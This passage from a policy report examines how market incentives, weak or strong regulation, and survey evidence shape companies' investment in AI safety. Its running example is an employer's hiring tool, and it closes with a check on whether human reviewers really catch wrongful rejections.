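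An employer may postpone testing an AI tool because it assumes the vendor has already tested it, while the vendor assumes customers will check the tool for their own purposes. Whether this leaves users less safe depends on who pays for mistakes.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing companies that build it into their business. The provider chooses its safety spending first. The companies then negotiate their fees, add safety work of their own and compete for customers. Only the companies lose reputation or face penalties when accidents happen.

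Each company in the model has a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider does not supply. If the target is 100 units and the provider supplies 40, the company adds 60. If the provider supplies 70, the company adds 30. The total stays at 100 unless the provider supplies more than that by itself. Up to that point, the provider's extra work saves the companies money without making anyone safer.

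Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes the companies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its fees don't reflect everything its safety work saves the companies. The companies would be willing to pay it more as a group, but each negotiates separately.

A company's target depends on how much accidents cost it. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad advice may lose customers, but wrongly rejecting an applicant usually costs the Denver employer nothing. The employer's target could therefore be close to zero, leaving applicants almost entirely dependent on the provider, which may be underinvesting. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, and the model doesn't cover catastrophic risks. The best outcome in the model may therefore still be bad for the people affected.

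In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum safety standard for companies that deploy AI raises safety only if they don't already exceed it. A very strict minimum can reduce profits so much that companies stop using the AI or the provider leaves the market.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a weak minimum safety standard can make AI products less safe than having no standard. In their model, a specialist company adapts a provider's general-purpose AI for a particular use. The two first agree how to share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. The provider then does its safety work, and the specialist adds more. Each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so doubling its contribution quadruples its cost.

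The table applies the numbers from two of their examples, assuming that the companies share revenue equally.

| Legal minimum | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the provider and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

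Under the weak rule, the provider knows that the specialist must reach a safety level of 0.49 with or without its help, so it stops contributing. Safety falls slightly, and the specialist does all the safety work for almost no profit. Higher minimums for both companies double safety and leave both better off. A promise between the companies would not achieve this, because the specialist would gain by cutting back once the provider had done its share. A law makes the promise credible, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

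Tsoy's model does not produce this backfiring. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining probably matters too. Laufer and colleagues' provider settles its share of the revenue before doing any work, so it can do less work and still collect that share. Tsoy's provider negotiates fees afterwards, when customers can see what they are paying for.

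Neither paper tests its predictions against data, and both assume that companies obey the legal minimum. That is a strong assumption for Colorado, given its cure period and tiny enforcement budget. But if it holds, a modest duty on deployers alone is the design most likely to fall short of its goals.

The Denver employer does less than the downstream companies in these models, because it buys a finished tool and doesn't adapt it. It can still check things the vendor can't, such as how the tool performs on the employer's own applicants, but even this may require data that another company holds. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, and describes supply chains in which the company that wants to check a system for bias lacks the sensitive data it needs. The developers of the underlying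 model may never see how real users behave. It therefore makes sense for the employer to negotiate terms with its supplier early in its preparation, so that it doesn't find out later that it can't run the test it planned.

### How safety teams win budgets

More than 120 of the studies in the review mention that companies give responsible-AI work, such as fairness testing and documentation, lower priority than other AI development. Staff said they could get more support for this work by making it easier, appealing to the company's long-term profits and reputation, or pointing to customer demand or the law.

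Deng and colleagues report that many studies found companies writing policies, creating jobs and setting aside money because they expected regulation, even before the law was in force. Staff could present safety work as a condition of staying in a regulated market instead of as optional. This worked particularly well in companies that already had legal and compliance departments.

Safety spending before a rule is certain seems to contradict the waiting model, in which doubt about a rule is a reason to postpone. The model assumes that a company acts like a single person who already knows what its errors cost. In practice, the people who know that a tool makes expensive mistakes may have no budget to fix them. When a law is likely, executives listen to them, and they may use the opportunity to get reusable controls that would have been worth buying even without the law. If this is right, postponing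 a deadline gives companies more time but also takes away the safety team's best argument for funding.

The evidence for this is broad but relies heavily on interviews, which were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies. Only two studies included controlled experiments. Most participants were in the United States or Europe, and many were building AI rather than using someone else's. People who remember persuading their managers may overestimate how much the law helped. Comparing budgets before and after a bill appeared would be more convincing.

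*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with less encouraging results. In August 2019, the researchers surveyed 1,245 managers at American health care, transportation and retail companies with at least 50 employees. Each manager read a short text about AI in business. For about a fifth of them, the text mentioned concerns such as bias and safety but no laws. The rest read about one of four kinds of regulation: a proposed general AI law, their own industry's regulator, existing law on matters such as negligence and discrimination, or California's privacy law.

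Managers who read about the general AI law planned to use AI in 0.55 fewer business processes, a drop of about 16 percent from the average of 3.4. They also planned to spend 3 percentage points more of their AI budget on developing a strategy, which received about 15 percent on average. Most of the increase would come from money for training employees to use AI and buying software. The total budget didn't change significantly in the full sample.

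All four texts led managers to rate AI safety as more important. A reminder of existing law reduced planned adoption at least as much as news of the proposed law did, even though it described duties these companies already had. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that managers don't usually have existing law in mind. The environmental managers in Thornton and colleagues' survey also seemed to treat news of penalties mainly as a reminder.

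While a company waits for precedents, adopting fewer AI tools is safer for applicants than cutting training, because employees still have to use the tools it has already bought. A larger strategy budget could help applicants if it paid for an inventory or test of those tools, but not if it only paid for presentations.

Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* stresses that the experiment measured plans. Managers committed no money by answering a seven-minute online survey. Most of the texts described new rules as taking effect in 2020, so the managers were reacting more to news of a rule than to doubt about whether it would arrive. They also answered years before chatbots became common at work. The journal article, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), reports the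 same trade-off between greater concern and lower adoption.

### How ready deployers say they are

Australia's National AI Centre, a government body, sponsors a regular index of organizations that deploy AI. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed 418 people responsible for AI strategy online in April and May 2025. Their organizations had at least 20 employees and had deployed AI or were deploying it. The index scores 45 practices, according to HRD's *Rise in firms 'leading' in AI adoption, says new report*.

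According to a press release reprinted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025), only 23 percent of the organizations had fully implemented human oversight, and many overestimate their capabilities. Because the figure counts only full implementation, the other 77 percent could include both an employer that rereads half its rejections and one that rereads none. The questions follow a voluntary national standard, so the answers show what organizations do when the standard itself doesn't compel them.

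Fifth Quadrant later let any organization assess itself online, and nearly 250 did. The company published the results as *Most Australian AI has no safety net*. These organizations chose to take part, so they probably care more about the subject than most.

European surveys mostly come from firms that sell consulting or data services, and their results depend heavily on the wording. Poland Insight (2026) reports that over 70 percent of medium and large Polish companies told the consultancy EY they were taking action to meet the AI Act, up 13 percentage points from a year earlier. But in a survey that EY, the data company CRIF and the events organizer Business Circle ran about a year before the Act's original August 2026 deadline, 64 percent of companies had taken little or no action, according to Vienna.at. The two surveys covered different companies at different times, but a company that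 had held one meeting about the Act could truthfully have said either that it was taking action or that it had taken little.

Some companies evidently felt prepared for the AI Act before they had started working on it. In Deloitte's *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024), 35.7 percent of companies felt well prepared for the Act, but only 26.2 percent had begun to deal with it.

These figures don't show how much money companies spent or why some have done little. A company might have compared the costs and decided to wait, or it might have got stuck on the first legal question, like the teams in the IAPP account. Researchers who checked New York employers' websites themselves found far less activity than most of these surveys suggest, although many of those employers may not have needed an audit.

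### What a late start costs

At the earlier rate of 100 wrongful rejections a year, reusable controls that caught half of them would give 50 more people a fair chance at an interview each year. In the divided example, these controls also save the company money from the start, so postponing them hurts both applicants and the company. A manager who treats all safety spending as compliance might still postpone them because the strict rule hasn't arrived.

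Missing logs cause several problems. If a rejected applicant sues, the employer can't show what its recruiter saw or considered. If the employer discovers that one version of the tool was faulty, it can't identify the applicants that version rejected and invite them to apply again. Without a baseline, it also can't tell whether a fixed version makes fewer mistakes than the old one.

Training takes time even when money is available. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, some data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and explained away suspicious results. Other practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without knowing what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their system was fair. Some tried to remove bias by deleting applicants' or customers' sex from the data, although a system can often infer it from other details. An employer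 that trains its first reviewer a month before a deadline should expect similar mistakes.

Fairness is harder to assess in newer tools, such as chatbots that interview applicants. When a tool only accepts or rejects applications, a company can count the outcomes for each group, but a chatbot can give an almost unlimited range of replies. Practitioners told researchers that they struggled to define a fair reply.

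Rushed work is often worse as well as more expensive. People in several of the studies said that short deadlines had limited them to superficial checks for bias when they could have done deeper ones. The late-start premium in the two-year example accounts for the higher price but not for rushed controls working less well, so the example probably makes waiting look better than it is.

### Paperwork without safety

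A company that prepares before anyone knows which methods work may also choose a poor one and keep it for years. Once it has signed a contract for an annual test, written a reporting template and trained staff to use it, replacing the test means admitting that the money was wasted. The same test may be of little use for assessing the next tool, particularly if the company moves from scoring applications to interviewing applicants with a chatbot.

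Tewari's advice for pilots is to build things that will survive a change of model or vendor. The Denver employer, for example, could keep its own set of past applications with carefully checked decisions and run them through any screening tool. If its test worked only with the current vendor's software, it would have to build a new one when the contract ended.

Even a good method can become a formality. Practitioners in the review worried that their companies' processes were becoming box-ticking exercises, often because they had too little time to do more. Deng and colleagues cite research by the legal scholar Lauren Edelman, who found that American companies responded to discrimination law by setting up personnel offices and formal procedures. Courts came to treat these as evidence of good faith even when the companies' practices had not changed. Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern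 in privacy law.

Early movers may set a low standard. If the first employers to offer "human review" have a recruiter click through a list of rejections, later employers may copy them, and a court may accept the practice because it has become common, which would make the law clearer without making applicants safer.

The objection applies most strongly to rule-specific paperwork, which the company in the divided example should postpone anyway. It applies less to logs, a tested way to switch the tool off, or a reviewer with real authority, because these can change what happens to someone. Deng and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators ask companies to show how they acted on the risks they found, rather than fill in a fixed template.

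An employer can run the same kind of check on itself. Suppose its reviewer has reread 2,000 rejections by its hiring tool and overruled none of them. The tool may be excellent, or the reviewer may be agreeing with it out of habit. To find out, the employer could add 20 old applications from people who became good employees, marked as rejected by the tool. If the reviewer overrules only two of those rejections, the review isn't working, even if its records are complete.
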